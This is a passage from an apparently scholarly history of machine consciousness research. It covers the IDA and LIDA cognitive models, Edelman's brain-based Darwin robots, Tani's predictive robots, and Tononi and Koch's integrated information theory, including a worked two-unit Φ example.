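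Baars and Franklin worked out how a system organized like IDA would perform the two tasks, but they did not report running the program on either. They recommended that readers compare these analyses with their own experience as well as with the many objective studies. Aleksander had defended introspection in much the same way, but Baars was a founder of the ASSC and was writing in a mainstream journal.

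Baars also accepted that a cycle similar to IDA's underlies much of human cognition, a much stronger claim than that IDA was a useful illustration. A table in the paper matches steps of the cycle to plausible locations in the brain. It matches the broadcast, for instance, to correlated firing between sensory areas and regions such as the frontal cortex and the hippocampus. Baars and Franklin (2007) made the connection with the brain in the title of their *Neural Networks* paper, *An architectural model of conscious and unconscious brain functions*.

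Baars and Franklin gave their boldest title, "Consciousness is computational", to a 2009 paper in the first issue of the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*. The abstract on PhilArchive is mostly about what consciousness does. They wrote that consciousness recruits resources for dealing with the current situation, regulates several kinds of learning, and presents current conditions and problems to a "self" system, an executive interpreter that they located in areas such as the frontal lobes.

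None of this amounts to a claim that IDA had experiences. The closest is a line in the 2003 description of the cycle, where the broadcast is "hypothesized to correspond to phenomenal consciousness", meaning subjective experience. That description covers both IDA and people, so a reader could apply the hypothesis to the software. But in their 2011 paper with Tamas Madl, Baars and Franklin wrote that in an artificial agent they meant only functional consciousness, the role that the broadcast plays. *LIDA* (Franklin, Madl and colleagues, 2014) took no position on subjective experience in artificial agents, or even in animals.

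These positions are consistent only with some qualification. If consciousness is a computation and IDA performs it, IDA ought to be conscious. Baars and Franklin could reply that IDA performs only a crude version of the computation. In 2014, Franklin and colleagues described the software's counterparts of mental phenomena as "very simple abstractions". They could also say that only the functions of consciousness are computational, but then the title overstates the theory. Franklin's caution meant that psychologists could use the model without first deciding whether IDA had feelings.

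### Relevance and the frame problem

Baars also worked with a second builder, Murray Shanahan, on the frame problem, the subject of a poster they had presented in Antwerp. AI researchers first encountered it as a technical difficulty about the effects of actions. Some philosophers, notably Jerry Fodor, saw a much larger problem in it. Almost anything a person knows could turn out to matter to a decision, and a system that checked every item for relevance would never finish. Yet people regularly draw on knowledge from unrelated subjects, as when they notice an analogy, without first sorting through everything they know.

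*Applying Global Workspace Theory to the Frame Problem* (Shanahan and Baars, 2005) proposed that a global workspace could handle the frame problem by combining parallel and serial processing. The workspace broadcasts one thing at a time, and many specialized processes respond at once, each with its own knowledge. The system can therefore search widely while following a single line of thought, and no central program has to search everything it knows. The paper tentatively concluded that consciousness may be closely linked to the brain's solution to the frame problem. It appeared in *Cognition*, a psychology journal, so the argument reached readers well outside AI.

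IDA makes the proposal concrete and shows where it is weakest. Baars and Franklin had claimed in 2003 that consciousness "solves the relevancy problem", and IDA shows how. A codelet typically responds when the broadcast contains information that fits its variables, so nothing has to calculate relevance centrally. But Franklin's team wrote those codelets for a small world of ships, dates and vacancies, and had already decided what would be relevant to what. Fodor's difficulty concerns situations that nobody has prepared for, where each process would still need a way to recognize that a message mattered to it, and the competition would need a way to rank the replies. A workspace makes the search faster, which may be a large part of the answer, but it doesn't by itself supply these judgements.

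### LIDA and the length of a conscious moment

LIDA added learning to IDA. Franklin's team had built IDA's knowledge by hand, whereas LIDA was to learn new objects, events and skills from whatever it broadcast. Each time something became conscious, LIDA would add it to memory, then let it decay unless later experience reinforced it. Franklin's team also gave feelings and emotions a larger part in motivating the agent. Much of this design went unimplemented for a long time. In 2014, Franklin and colleagues described learning as mostly conceptual, because they had only recently released the software framework. The publication list of CCRG, Franklin's research group, includes two further papers, one on motivation from 2020 and one on learning from 2021.

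*The Timing of the Cognitive Cycle* (Madl, Baars and Franklin, 2011) was the most detailed attempt to connect the model with brain data. It used published experiments on people to estimate how many milliseconds (ms, or thousandths of a second) each phase of a cycle lasts in a simple task.

| Phase | Estimate | Examples of the human evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 80–100 ms after the stimulus | Electrodes in epilepsy patients' brains revealed an object's category by 100 ms; magnetic pulses to the brain disrupted vision most at 80–100 ms |
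| Start of the conscious broadcast | 200–280 ms after the stimulus | Electrodes in the brain showed differences between seen and unseen words at 200–300 ms; recordings from outside the head put the start of awareness at about 240 or 270 ms |
| Choice of action | 60–110 ms after the broadcast starts | Differences between the timing of brain signals and of decisions or responses, in several experiments |

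Adding the last two phases gives 260 to 390 ms for a whole cycle. The estimate for choosing an action is the roughest, because Madl and colleagues obtained most of the figures by subtraction. In one experiment, people responded after about 279 ms on average, and a burst of fast brain activity began at 200 ms. Madl and colleagues subtracted 200 from 279, took off another 20 ms for the signal to reach the hand, and arrived at about 60 ms. They excluded a 20 ms result from another experiment as an outlier.

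The estimate for the broadcast has a different weakness, because it assumes that consciousness is a broadcast, which a critic of the theory would dispute. Madl and colleagues proposed to date the start of conscious processing from when areas beyond the sensory cortex become highly active, which is a reasonable measure if that assumption holds. The experiments with seen and unseen words are better evidence because they used the contrastive method, but even they can't easily separate having an experience from preparing to report it.

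Madl and colleagues then built two software agents. The first had to press a button when a light turned green. They set its main timings from the brain data, for example by running the attention codelets every 200 ms. Over 30 trials the agent took an average of 283 ms, while people take about 200 ms. They attributed the difference mainly to people preparing for a signal they expect, which LIDA could not yet do. They also compared their timings with those of ACT-R, an older cognitive model that coordinates its parts with a central set of rules. ACT-R's estimates for perceiving, deciding and moving add up to 235 ms, so reaction times alone give no reason to prefer a model with a conscious broadcast.

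The second agent concerned whether consciousness comes in separate moments, like the frames of a film. In Allport's 1968 experiment, a line repeatedly appeared in twelve successive positions up a screen, followed by an equally long blank period. Viewers adjusted the speed until they no longer saw movement, only twelve lines flickering together. If conscious moments were completely separate, the movement should disappear at two settings, one twice as long as the other, so viewers who began with a slow display should have stopped at a very different setting from those who began with a fast one. The averages were 95.5 ms and 81.4 ms, far from double, and Allport rejected the idea of separate moments.

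LIDA's moments are separate, but something in one moment can persist into the next, like the afterglow on an old television screen. With this feature, the agent stopped seeing movement at 96 ms whether the display was speeding up or slowing down. A version without the blank period gave 84 ms in both directions, against 86.2 and 70.7 ms for people. The agent reproduced the main result, although it matched people much better in one direction than in the other. Madl and colleagues had shown that Allport's finding does not rule out every theory of separate moments, but not that human consciousness works this way. They said themselves that consistent results from adjusted parameters do not prove the model.

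### Dehaene's group took its own route

Dehaene and his colleagues developed the same theory with simulated neurons. According to Gamez, their 1998 model of the Stroop task came with predictions about brain scans, drugs and the brain's molecular biology. Their 2003 model explained the attentional blink as the result of competition for the workspace. Once a first target has activated distant parts of the brain, a second target is less able to do the same. Local areas still process it, but the result does not reach the areas responsible for memory and report. In 2005 Dehaene and Changeux used another simulation to study spontaneous activity in the workspace neurons and the transitions between waking and sleep, anaesthesia or coma.

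Gamez describes these models alongside IDA and records no borrowing between them. The 1998 model could hardly have depended on IDA, which Franklin's team was only beginning to describe in print that year. Dehaene must have known of IDA later, since he and Franklin spoke in the same session at Banbury. The influence that is easy to document runs the other way, because Baars and Franklin cited the work of Dehaene's group as evidence for the theory that their software implemented. (Dehaene did write about conscious machines in 2017, but that was a separate undertaking.)

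The two groups needed different things from a model. An experimenter with a brain scanner can compare simulated neurons with real ones fairly directly, but a codelet has no obvious counterpart in a scan. A neuroscientist could therefore accept everything in Baars's theory and still have little use for Franklin's program. In 2003 Baars and Franklin suggested that codelets might correspond to the neuronal groups in the theory of Gerald Edelman, at whose institute Baars worked, but by 2014 Franklin and his co-authors stated plainly that LIDA was not intended to model brains.

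The attentional blink shows how close the two approaches could come. LIDA allows only one conscious content in each cycle, and Madl and colleagues pointed out that people miss the second target most often when it comes about 225 ms after the first, roughly when the first broadcast would be starting. Franklin's team later built an agent that reproduced the blink from existing human data. The team argued that a general model could eventually explain things a specialized one could not, such as why emotionally arousing targets are easier to notice. The agent could not demonstrate this because the team had not yet programmed the emotions.

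### Was the model too flexible to test?

Franklin had told the Banbury workshop that IDA's hypotheses were "hopefully testable". Four years later, Franklin and colleagues listed eight, hoping to entice experimentalists to test them. One was that people have a memory for recent events that fades within hours, and that conscious events can enter long-term memory for facts and experiences only through it. Another was that the memory for recognizing things is separate from the memory for facts about them. They supported this partly with studies of the amnesic patient H.M., who could benefit from earlier exposure to patterns without remembering that he had seen them. A third was that every memory system relies on consciousness to update it, so purely subliminal learning should have small effects.

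Experiments could show that these claims about people are wrong. If people learned large amounts of lasting information from stimuli they never consciously perceived, that would count strongly against the third hypothesis. But most of the evidence Franklin and colleagues offered predated the model, and they acknowledged that many of the hypotheses would be hard to test with existing methods. The 2003 paper's predictions were also cautious. For example, Baars and Franklin expected automatic skills to depend on the basal ganglia and effortful tasks on the prefrontal cortex, which fitted what brain researchers already believed.

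The prediction with the most support came from Baars's theory and did not need the software. Baars had proposed global broadcasting before anyone could test it directly in people. By 2005, Franklin and colleagues could point to dozens of studies in which conscious stimuli activated the brain widely and unconscious ones did not. Those results fit Baars's theory, but they also fit Dehaene's very different simulations, so they don't show that attention codelets, nine steps or a memory that fades within hours are the right details to add to the theory.

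A sceptic could object that a model with so many parts can accommodate almost any result. Franklin and colleagues raised a similar concern in 2005, when they asked how such a broad model could produce anything useful. They also stated that IDA did not predict numerical data from experiments. The estimated length of the cycle changed considerably. Baars and Franklin conjectured a minimum of 200 ms in 2003, Franklin and colleagues gave 100 to 200 ms in 2005, and the 2011 estimate was 260 to 390 ms. Scientists should revise estimates when they get better data, but the model was compatible with all three estimates, so none of them tested it much. Similarly, LIDA could fit an experiment that had counted against separate conscious moments because it allows one moment to persist into the next.

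They first replied that breadth is necessary because perception, memory and decision-making depend on one another too much to be fully understood one at a time. They also argued that a model of a single task may explain only that task. This is a good reason to build broad models, but it does not answer the sceptic's question about what evidence would count against this one.

The better reply came in 2011, when Madl and colleagues proposed to look for a single set of internal parameters that would reproduce many different experiments without readjustment. If they could not find one, the model would need revision, and the parameters that needed readjusting would show which part was at fault. This is a real test because each added experiment makes a lucky fit less likely. By 2014 they had four agents that reproduced earlier experiments on people. One responded 20 ms faster when a cue had appeared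 on the same side as the target, as people do. But Madl and colleagues had also said that at least one parameter, the rate at which an agent samples its surroundings, would have to be found anew for each agent. Franklin's team still called the four agents a first step towards identifying the fixed set.

Baars counted the work as part of the theory's scientific record. *Global Workspace Dynamics* (Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy, 2013), published in a psychology journal, presented the theory as an account of how the cortex produces conscious contents. The paper listed Madl's timing study with Baars's own books and reviews among the theory's applications to empirical findings.

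## Edelman's institute: neuroscientists who built robots

Unlike Franklin, Gerald Edelman wanted the parts of his machines to correspond to parts of a brain. At The Neurosciences Institute, first in New York and later in La Jolla, California, he and his colleagues built what they called brain-based devices, robots controlled by a detailed simulation of a nervous system. Edelman had won his Nobel Prize for work on antibodies before he turned to the brain. His group published much of its robot work in neuroscience journals.

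### Selection and reentry

In *Neural Darwinism*, Edelman (1993) thought two observations ruled out the idea that the brain is a computer. First, the brain's fine wiring differs between individuals of the same species far more than any engineered machine could tolerate. Second, the world does not come divided into labelled objects and events, so each animal has to divide it up in its own way. Edelman proposed that brains work more like the immune system, which makes a huge variety of antibodies in advance and then multiplies the cells whose antibodies fit an infection.

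In Edelman's theory, the brain selects groups of hundreds to thousands of strongly interconnected neurons. As a brain grows, its cells divide, move, connect and die in ways that the genes do not exactly determine, so each individual has many slightly different groups. Experience then strengthens the connections of the groups that took part in useful behaviour and weakens others.

Selection alone would leave the brain's separate maps of colour, shape and motion uncoordinated. Edelman's solution was reentry, continual two-way signalling between groups of neurons along many parallel connections. He distinguished it from feedback, in which a system corrects errors through a single channel with a defined input and output. In reentry, groups in different maps that respond to the same object keep activating one another until their firing is correlated in time, so no master area has to assemble the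 result.

Crick and Koch were working on the same problem as Edelman, and both theories drew on recordings of synchronized firing in cats. Edelman's group built a simulation that reproduced the cats' different responses to one long bar and two short ones. Edelman also cited an experiment in which the correlation between a cat's two hemispheres disappeared after researchers cut the fibres joining them. But his theory was controversial among neuroscientists. Crick had criticized it in a 1989 article called "Neural Edelmanism", and Edelman replied that Crick and other critics had misunderstood selection.

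### Why the theory needed a body

Edelman wrote that "perception depends upon action." An animal moves its eyes, head and limbs, and the resulting changes in its sensations help it tell one thing from another. A theory of perception therefore has to include the brain areas that control movement, and the loop that runs from them through the world and back to the senses. Edelman thought it hard to work out what such a system would do, even knowing the activity of every part, so his group simulated the whole system.

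Darwin III was simulated entirely on a supercomputer. It had one movable eye and a four-jointed arm with a sense of touch, and simulated objects moved at random across its view. It also had built-in preferences, which Edelman called values, like those that evolution gives an animal. One was that seeing is better than not seeing, so whenever something strongly stimulated the centre of the retina, the simulation strengthened the connections that had just been active. With practice, the eye learned to follow objects and the arm learned to touch them, though nobody had programmed either behaviour. Darwin III also came to sort 55 different objects into two classes. Without the values, its behaviour did not converge on anything.

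Edelman saw a weakness in this approach, because the same people had designed both the nervous system and its world and might have fitted one to the other without noticing. The group therefore put the next simulation, Darwin IV, in charge of a wheeled robot a metre high, with a camera and a sensitive snout. In a real room, lighting, distance and angle also vary without a programmer having to plan it. After touching a series of blocks, Darwin IV learned to sort them by how much light they reflected.

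Edelman denied that the brain is a computer, but he used computers to simulate brains. He objected to treating the brain as a machine that follows instructions, not to simulating it. His team programmed the anatomy and the rules by which connections change, and left the behaviour to develop.

### Darwin VIII and the red diamond

Seth, McKinstry, Edelman and Krichmar (2004) described Darwin VIII, the robot that tested reentry most directly, in *Visual binding through reentrant connectivity and dynamic synchronization in a brain-based device*. Tononi, who worked with Edelman before developing his own theory, had helped build an earlier simulation that could tell several objects apart through reentry between nine visual areas. The simulation used only a few stimuli, all of the same scale, whereas Darwin VIII had to handle objects whose apparent size and position changed as it drove around.

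According to a shorter workshop paper by the same four people, *Visual binding, reentry, and neuronal synchrony in a physically situated brain-based device*, the robot's nervous system had 28 areas, 53,450 neuronal units and about 1.7 million connections. Four kinds of area represented successive stages of the visual system, from V1 to the inferotemporal cortex. One area controlled where the robot turned, others responded to sounds on the left and right, and a value system regulated learning.

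The intermediate visual areas had separate sets of units for red, green, vertical edges and diagonal edges, which made the task hard. If a red diamond and a green diamond were both in view, the units for red, green and diagonal edges were all active, but that activity alone didn't show which diamond was red. Seth and colleagues therefore gave each unit one number for how strongly it was firing and another for its phase, or when in a cycle it fired. Units with similar phases counted as firing in synchrony.

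The experiment went roughly as follows:

1. Darwin VIII moved around by itself and looked at several objects that had features in common.
2. One object, such as the red diamond, was the target, and the researchers paired it with a sound that the robot preferred from the start.
3. The value system adjusted the connections, and after some time the robot turned towards the target because of how it looked.
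4. The researchers recorded the simulated neurons as it did so. The units responding to the red diamond's colour and edges shared one phase, and those responding to the green diamond shared another.
5. They cut some of the reentrant connections at different stages of the experiment, and found that the robot needed these connections, and the synchrony they produced, to succeed at the task.

The lesions are the best part of the design, because without them the synchrony might have been a side effect. They show how Darwin VIII worked, but not that a brain works the same way, and Seth and colleagues' main claim was only that reentry and synchrony *can* bind features effectively. The main rival explanation was that areas at the front or side of the brain bind features by directing attention to one place at a time. Seth and colleagues describe no such area in Darwin VIII that could have taken over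 after the lesion, but a brain might have both mechanisms.

Neither paper's summary mentions consciousness. Gamez included the Darwin robots in his review of machine consciousness, but the builders of Darwin VIII presented their work as a study of vision, and the neuroscience journal *Cerebral Cortex* published it as one.

### Mental rotation in Darwin XIII

Another of the group's robots came closer to what people would ordinarily call an experience. When people decide whether two drawings show the same object, they take longer the further one is turned from the other, as if they were rotating it in their heads. McKinstry, Fleischer and colleagues (2016), in *Imagery May Arise from Associations Formed through Sensory Experience*, proposed that this ability comes from having watched things turn. The paper appeared two years after Edelman's death, with him as last author.

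Darwin XIII was a humanoid robot 50 centimetres high with 20,359 simulated neurons. It saw a wooden shape for one second, waited a second while a blind blocked its view, and then saw either the same shape or its mirror image, possibly turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. If the shapes matched, it had to touch a panel. McKinstry and colleagues trained five versions of the network to do this with shapes in the same orientation. At that stage all five treated a rotated shape as a different one, which is what we would expect if nothing else had taught them about rotation.

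The researchers then let the robot watch each shape turn anticlockwise, and switched off learning. In the next test it answered correctly on 294 of 320 trials, including 154 of the 160 on which the shapes matched. Its response time rose in proportion to the angle. In the simulated area that had learned the sequence, activity passed through the patterns for the orientations in between, even though the robot could no longer see.

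The resemblance to people is partly a result of the design. The network stepped through its stored views in order until one matched the view in memory, so matches that needed more steps took longer. It had also learned the sequence in only one direction. In one trial the second view was 90 degrees on from the first, and the network returned to the first by continuing through 180 and 270 degrees. A person would presumably have turned the shape back. McKinstry and colleagues said they were not claiming that Darwin XIII rotated images as a human does, only that learned sequences could support the ability. They also defined imagery by the kind of representation present when the stimulus is absent, which let them test for it without deciding whether the robot experienced a mental picture.

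### Edelman's plan for a conscious artifact

Edelman published a theory of consciousness in the late 1980s, but Krichmar (2021) writes in *Edelman's Steps Toward a Conscious Artifact* that until 2006 he thought a conscious machine either impossible or not worth the effort. His institute had a weekly "Build A Brain" group of theoreticians, engineers and neuroscientists. One day in 2006, Krichmar reported on AISB'06, a British AI convention, and on the state of machine consciousness. Later that day, at a meeting in La Jolla, Edelman set out a plan for making a conscious machine. Krichmar suggests that his report helped prompt the plan.

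If Krichmar is right, this is one of the few recorded times when news of the builders' field changed what a leading neuroscientist wanted to do. The evidence is his own notes as a participant, which he wrote up fifteen years later, and as far as he knows Edelman never published the plan. The plan included a simulated thalamus and cortex, a value system, communication and thought. The thalamus lies deep in the brain and exchanges signals with nearly all of the cortex. Edelman believed that reentry between the two, which he called the dynamic core, gives rise to conscious experience. Krichmar guesses that by "thought" Edelman meant mental simulation and imagination, which would make Darwin XIII a small step in that direction.

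Edelman, Gally and Baars argued in *Biology of Consciousness* (2011) that the dynamic core and Baars's global workspace are closely related hypotheses. They concluded that there was now enough evidence to consider designing and building a conscious artifact, which implies that they did not think any Darwin robot was already conscious.

Their reason for building robots was much the same as Aleksander's. According to White and Tani (2016), who quote the paper at length, Edelman and his co-authors advised accepting that nobody can trace every chain of causes in a living brain. They thought a robot with a simulated brain "would be key to success" because researchers can record everything in that brain. They also thought a particular mental property, such as imagery, might need far fewer simulated neurons than a brain has. That would help a laboratory with limited computers, but it is a conjecture,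 and Darwin XIII supports it only if one accepts McKinstry and colleagues' definition of imagery.

Jason Fleischer and colleagues at the institute criticized the builders in *The case for using brain-based devices to study consciousness* (2011), a chapter in a book edited by Krichmar and Hiroaki Wagatsuma. They found it striking how little attention artificial consciousness had paid to mechanisms. They complained that many of its models specified no neural mechanism, and that the field put great and "perhaps undue" emphasis on purely phenomenological models, which reproduce appearances without their causes. They had looked at the field's work and cited Aleksander, Haikonen, Chella, Shanahan and the 2003 collection that Holland edited.

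The criticism is fair to IDA, whose designers admitted as much. It is less fair to Aleksander, who drew on neurophysiology and gave VisAw about as many simulated neurons as Darwin XIII had, though he did not lesion his model or compare it with data from people. Despite this criticism, Fleischer and colleagues still hoped that a machine with the necessary and sufficient properties of consciousness might be the forerunner of a useful new class of robots.

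### Which signs of consciousness could a robot show?

In an interview for Web of Stories, Edelman said that people accept that others are conscious because their nervous systems have a common origin and they can compare their experiences in language. A robot built to his plan would have neither at the start, so its designers would have to copy the anatomy and give it some way to report experiences.

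The institute's most specific list of signs of consciousness was for animals. In *Criteria for consciousness in humans and other mammals* (2005), Seth, Baars and David Edelman, also of the institute, set out what human consciousness involves and looked for the same things in other species. Their benchmark was accurate report. Because most animals cannot report in words, the researchers added features of the brain, above all widespread, fast, low-amplitude activity in the thalamus and cortex that changes with the task. They suggested more than a dozen further properties for comparing species.

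Accurate report is the easiest sign of consciousness for a robot to imitate. Darwin XIII touched a panel when two shapes matched and was usually right, but Weiskrantz's blindsight patients were also usually right when they guessed. A robot would also need something like the commentary keys those patients used to indicate whether they had seen something or guessed, and its designers would have to make sure they had not just wired the keys to a measure of signal strength. Krichmar thought that before robots had language, one device might report its state and intentions to another, and he took this as a sign of some self-awareness. Networked thermostats also report their states to each other, so the robots' exchange would have to be much richer to be strong evidence of self-awareness.

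A simulation could also meet the requirement for widespread activity. In Darwin VIII, synchronized circuits extended across many areas, and the researchers could measure them exactly. The requirement involving the thalamus is harder to meet. Darwin XIII had 441 "thalamic" neurons, but they only passed on the camera image and received nothing back from the simulated cortex, so the model lacked the loop that Edelman thought responsible for consciousness. Other models at the institute included the loop. Krichmar recounts that detailed simulations of the thalamus and neocortex went through cycles of sleep and waking and produced rhythms like those that accompany conscious thought. According to a 2009 Slashdot post about an interview Edelman gave to *Discover*, his latest model at the time had a million neurons and almost half a billion connections.

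A robot with such a simulation might satisfy most of the brain criteria in simulated form. Whether that would count depends on a dispute the criteria were not designed to settle. Synchronous firing in a cat's neurons consists of electrical events happening together in tissue, while in Darwin VIII's simulated units it consisted of a computer holding similar numbers for them. A functionalist would accept the numbers. Block would have counted the same oscillation in silicon as good evidence, but a description of an oscillation in a computer's memory may not be the same oscillation.

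The criteria also draw much of their support from shared ancestry. Seth and colleagues argued from features that mammals share, which suggest that consciousness is a biological adaptation of mammals as a group. For birds and octopuses, they had to rely on more distant similarities. In the companion paper *Identifying hallmarks of consciousness in non-mammalian species*, Edelman, Baars and Seth looked for related structures and physiological signs of conscious states. If an engineer deliberately copies those features into a robot, their presence is evidence of the engineer's skill, and it supports a claim of consciousness only if the theory used to choose the features is right.

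### Who took up the work

At the ASSC, the institute's researchers were better known for their work on animals than for their robots. In *A Scientific Method for the Study of Animal Consciousness*, Edelman and Seth (2006) announced a tutorial for the Oxford meeting on commentary keys for monkeys, the anatomy of bird brains and the difference between sensory and higher-order consciousness. Edelman and Seth's tutorial competed for an audience with the builders' own, although Seth, one of its two teachers, had worked on Darwin VIII. The next year, according to the University of Sussex, the 2005 criteria formed the basis of a plenary session in Las Vegas.

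Research on machines eventually drew on the criteria. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* (2019) lists them among the earlier work it builds on. It included them as a method for judging minds unlike ours, not because anyone had applied them to a Darwin robot.

It is harder to tell who used the robots. Sussex's repository lists 52 Google Scholar citations for the 2004 Darwin VIII paper, but the count is undated. That is a respectable but small number for a paper with a Nobel laureate among its authors, and it does not separate citations by roboticists from those by neuroscientists. The group published in neuroscience journals as well as in *IEEE Robotics and Automation* and the *International Journal of Robotics & Automation*. Krichmar later moved to the University of California, Irvine, and co-edited the book on robots in which Fleischer's chapter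 appeared. The clearest use of Edelman's argument for building a conscious artifact is in White and Tani's paper, which came from an electrical engineering department.

Uptake among brain laboratories was limited partly because a device like Darwin VIII required a lot of time and skill. A laboratory could investigate binding by synchrony by recording from animals or scanning people with equipment it already had. Following up the robot work would have required roboticists, programmers and a cluster of computers, and the laboratory would still have had to check the result in a brain.

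### Jun Tani's simpler robots

The roboticist Jun Tani arrived at similar questions while simulating much less anatomy. His networks have a lower level that responds to rapid changes in the surroundings and a higher level that tracks longer patterns. The higher level predicts the next sensory input, and the network adjusts itself based on the errors.

In 1998, Tani described a robot whose learning alternated between phases when its predictions were good and phases when they failed. He proposed that a "minimal self" appears during the phases of failure. Nothing in the system separates the robot from its surroundings until a prediction fails. He compared this with the philosopher Martin Heidegger's example of someone hammering who notices the hammer only when it breaks.

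In 1999 Tani and Stefano Nolfi had a robot navigate a maze, and in 2003 Tani used a robot arm that handled an object. In both experiments, reducing prediction errors led the network to divide its continuous stream of sensation and movement into reusable pieces. The higher level then learned to predict the order of the pieces. Tani took this as the beginning of a self that can refer to itself, since the robot could now rearrange its own past activity. Anyone can check the division into pieces in the network, but the word "self" is an interpretation, which Dietrich would probably have considered hopeful naming.

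White and Tani point out that none of this required a simulated brain. They answer the complaint that the robots are too simple by arguing that a simple system lets researchers isolate the essential features. Edelman's group had to defend each simulated area by its resemblance to anatomy, so a neuroscientist could say exactly where Darwin VIII departed from a real visual system. Tani's robots offer less to check against a brain, yet White and Tani claim more for them. They suggest that such systems might be conscious in a purer way than animals, and announce a further paper on how the robots "demonstrate consciousness in their normal operations".

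They also argue that robots could overcome the privacy of experience, because researchers can know everything that happens inside a robot. A complete record of Tani's robot would show when its predictions failed and how each connection changed in response. It would not show whether the failure felt like anything to the robot. The participants at Banbury had made the same objection to every mechanism proposed there.

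## Tononi and Koch: from recipes for conscious machines to ruling out computers

Giulio Tononi tried to avoid that objection by starting from experience instead of a mechanism. He asked what all experiences have in common, and then what a physical system would need in order to share those properties. The result, integrated information theory (IIT), applies to anything made of interacting parts, so someone who accepts it can in principle work out whether a given machine is conscious. Tononi first used it to look for the ingredients of a conscious machine. Thirteen years later, he and Koch argued that a conventional computer would experience almost nothing, whatever program it ran.

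### Tononi's ingredients in 2001

In his abstract for the Banbury workshop, Tononi proposed that consciousness is integrated information. Each conscious state carries information in the technical sense because it rules out billions of other states the person could have been in. Each state is also a whole that cannot be split into independent parts. Tononi's measure, which he then called complexity, depended on how much information a group of elements can exchange between its two parts when divided.

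Tononi supported the idea with two comparisons within the brain. By his figures, the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has about 50 billion neurons, against 30 billion in the cortex and thalamus, yet a person can lose all of it without much change in experience, so the number of neurons can't be what matters. In dreamless sleep, the cortex keeps its anatomy and stays about as active as in waking, but its activity becomes highly synchronized and consciousness disappears. Tononi predicted that integrated information would be low in both the cerebellum and the dreamlessly sleeping cortex.

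Experimenters could test this with brain imaging, but only coarsely, and they could not manipulate a living brain freely. Tononi therefore called large-scale simulations of brain circuits an "equally important avenue", because the researcher knows every parameter and can change any of them. He added that this work could provide guidelines for an architecture that would give a machine conscious experience. Builders had been making the same case for years, and now a brain researcher was making it to an audience that included several of them. He did not say whether a simulation with the right architecture would itself be conscious or would only show engineers what to build, a distinction that later decided his view of computers.

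### What a machine could do without

By 2008 Koch had taken up Tononi's theory. In an article for *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, he and Tononi wrote that they expected someone to create a conscious machine eventually, and they began with what it would not need. They assumed that if an evolved organism can be conscious without something, a machine can too. They then looked for people who lacked something but were still conscious.

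| Not required | Koch and Tononi's evidence |
|---|---|
| Contact with the surroundings | Dreamers are largely paralysed and notice almost nothing around them, yet can have vivid experiences |
| Emotion | Some people with damage to the front of the brain are indifferent even to their own condition, but see and hear much as others do |
| Selective attention | People engrossed in a film remain aware of some of their surroundings |
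| Memory | The amnesic patient H.M. formed no new long-term memories after his operation and was plainly conscious |
| Self-reflection | People are intensely aware of the world while playing a fast video game, without thinking about themselves |
| Language | Some patients lose the use of words and remain conscious, and infants never had it |

Most builders were working on the things in the left-hand column. Aleksander's conditions included attention and emotion, Franklin's software depended on attention and memory, and Holland and Goodman expected consciousness to begin with a robot's model of itself. Koch and Tononi thought such abilities might help a machine survive but were probably unnecessary for experience. They did not name any of the builders, although Koch had spent three days with several of them in 2001. Their examples of existing work were two Sony robots and a vision system by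 Tomaso Poggio, a neuroscientist at MIT. Their short magazine article is weak evidence of what they thought of anyone's research, but its argument gave readers a reason to think that the builders were reproducing the wrong things.

The argument is weaker than the table makes it seem. Each case shows that a person can be conscious without one of these abilities, but none shows that anything could be conscious without all of them. Most of the people in the examples also had the missing ability earlier in life. Koch and Tononi conceded part of this when they allowed that consciousness might need interaction with the world in early childhood to develop.

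To explain what a machine does need, Koch and Tononi compared a person with a photodiode, a simple light sensor, in front of a screen that turns on and off. Both can distinguish light from dark. The photodiode has only two possible states, so registering dark rules out one alternative. A person who sees a dark screen rules out many more, such as a red screen, the Statue of Liberty or a child's piano recital. Having many possible states is not enough, though. The sensor chip of a one-megapixel camera can be in 2 to the power of 1,000,000 states even if each photodiode only registers on or off, but the photodiodes don't affect one another, so the chip is a million separate two-state devices. They concluded that anything conscious has to be a single integrated system with a very large number of possible states.

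They also proposed a test in which an examiner shows the machine a picture, such as a still from the film *Repo Man*, and asks for a concise description. A person sees at once that the still shows a robbery, probably in a liquor store, and that one man has his hands up because another is pointing a gun at him. To count as conscious as a person, the machine would have to describe this and any other scene so well that a human judge could not tell its answers from a person's, which no program came close to doing in 2008.

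The test examines behaviour, not the internal organization that the theory is about. Koch and Tononi connected the two by reasoning that a single system with a huge repertoire of informative states should be good at telling one scene from countless others, but a different kind of system might be good at it too. AI systems running on ordinary digital chips can now describe film stills fluently, and on Koch and Tononi's later view those systems would experience next to nothing even if their descriptions were perfect. The test is the clearest example of something in the article that they could no longer defend six years later.

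Koch and Tononi saw two ways to build a conscious machine: copying the mammalian brain, or starting with a simplified mammal-like design and letting it evolve. They preferred the second for practical reasons. Scientists had published the complete wiring of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986, but more than two decades later nobody had a working model of how its nervous system functioned. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons. They did not object that a simulated brain would be the wrong kind of thing to have experiences.

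### Calculating Φ for two units

The theory's measure of integration is Φ (phi), which a system of two units, A and B, can illustrate. Each unit is either on or off, and at every tick of a clock it copies the other's previous state. If both are off now, both must have been off one tick earlier. The present state therefore rules out three of the four possible earlier states, which amounts to two bits of information.

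If the connection from A to B is cut and a coin toss decides what B does, A's state still reveals what B was doing a moment ago, but B's state reveals nothing about A, so one bit is lost. Cutting the connection from B to A instead also loses one bit. The pair is more than two single units because separating them always loses information.

In a one-way chain, A drives B but nothing in the system drives A. The calculation always uses the cut that disrupts the system least, and cutting B's influence on A disrupts nothing because B has no such influence. The chain therefore scores zero. So does any longer chain, and any network in which signals only travel forward, because later units never influence earlier ones.

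The full calculation also covers how the present state affects the next one, and it compares whole structures of causes and effects instead of simply counting bits. Koch (2014) presented the 2014 version of the theory in a set of slides, *The Biology of Consciousness*. In that version, a pair of units that copy each other has a Φ of 1 and a feed-forward system has a Φ of 0. The slides include a light sensor with such a loop, labelled "minimally conscious". Koch was therefore willing to credit a two-part device with a trace of experience, and had no general prejudice against machines.

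*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) sets out the current version of the theory, which uses two quantities. The first, φs, measures how integrated a set of units is, judged by the cut that damages it least. Among overlapping sets, only the one with the highest φs counts as a conscious entity, which IIT's proponents call a complex. The second, Φ, is the sum of all the irreducible causes and effects within the complex, together with the ways they overlap, and corresponds to how much consciousness there is. Values of Φ from different versions of the theory are not comparable.

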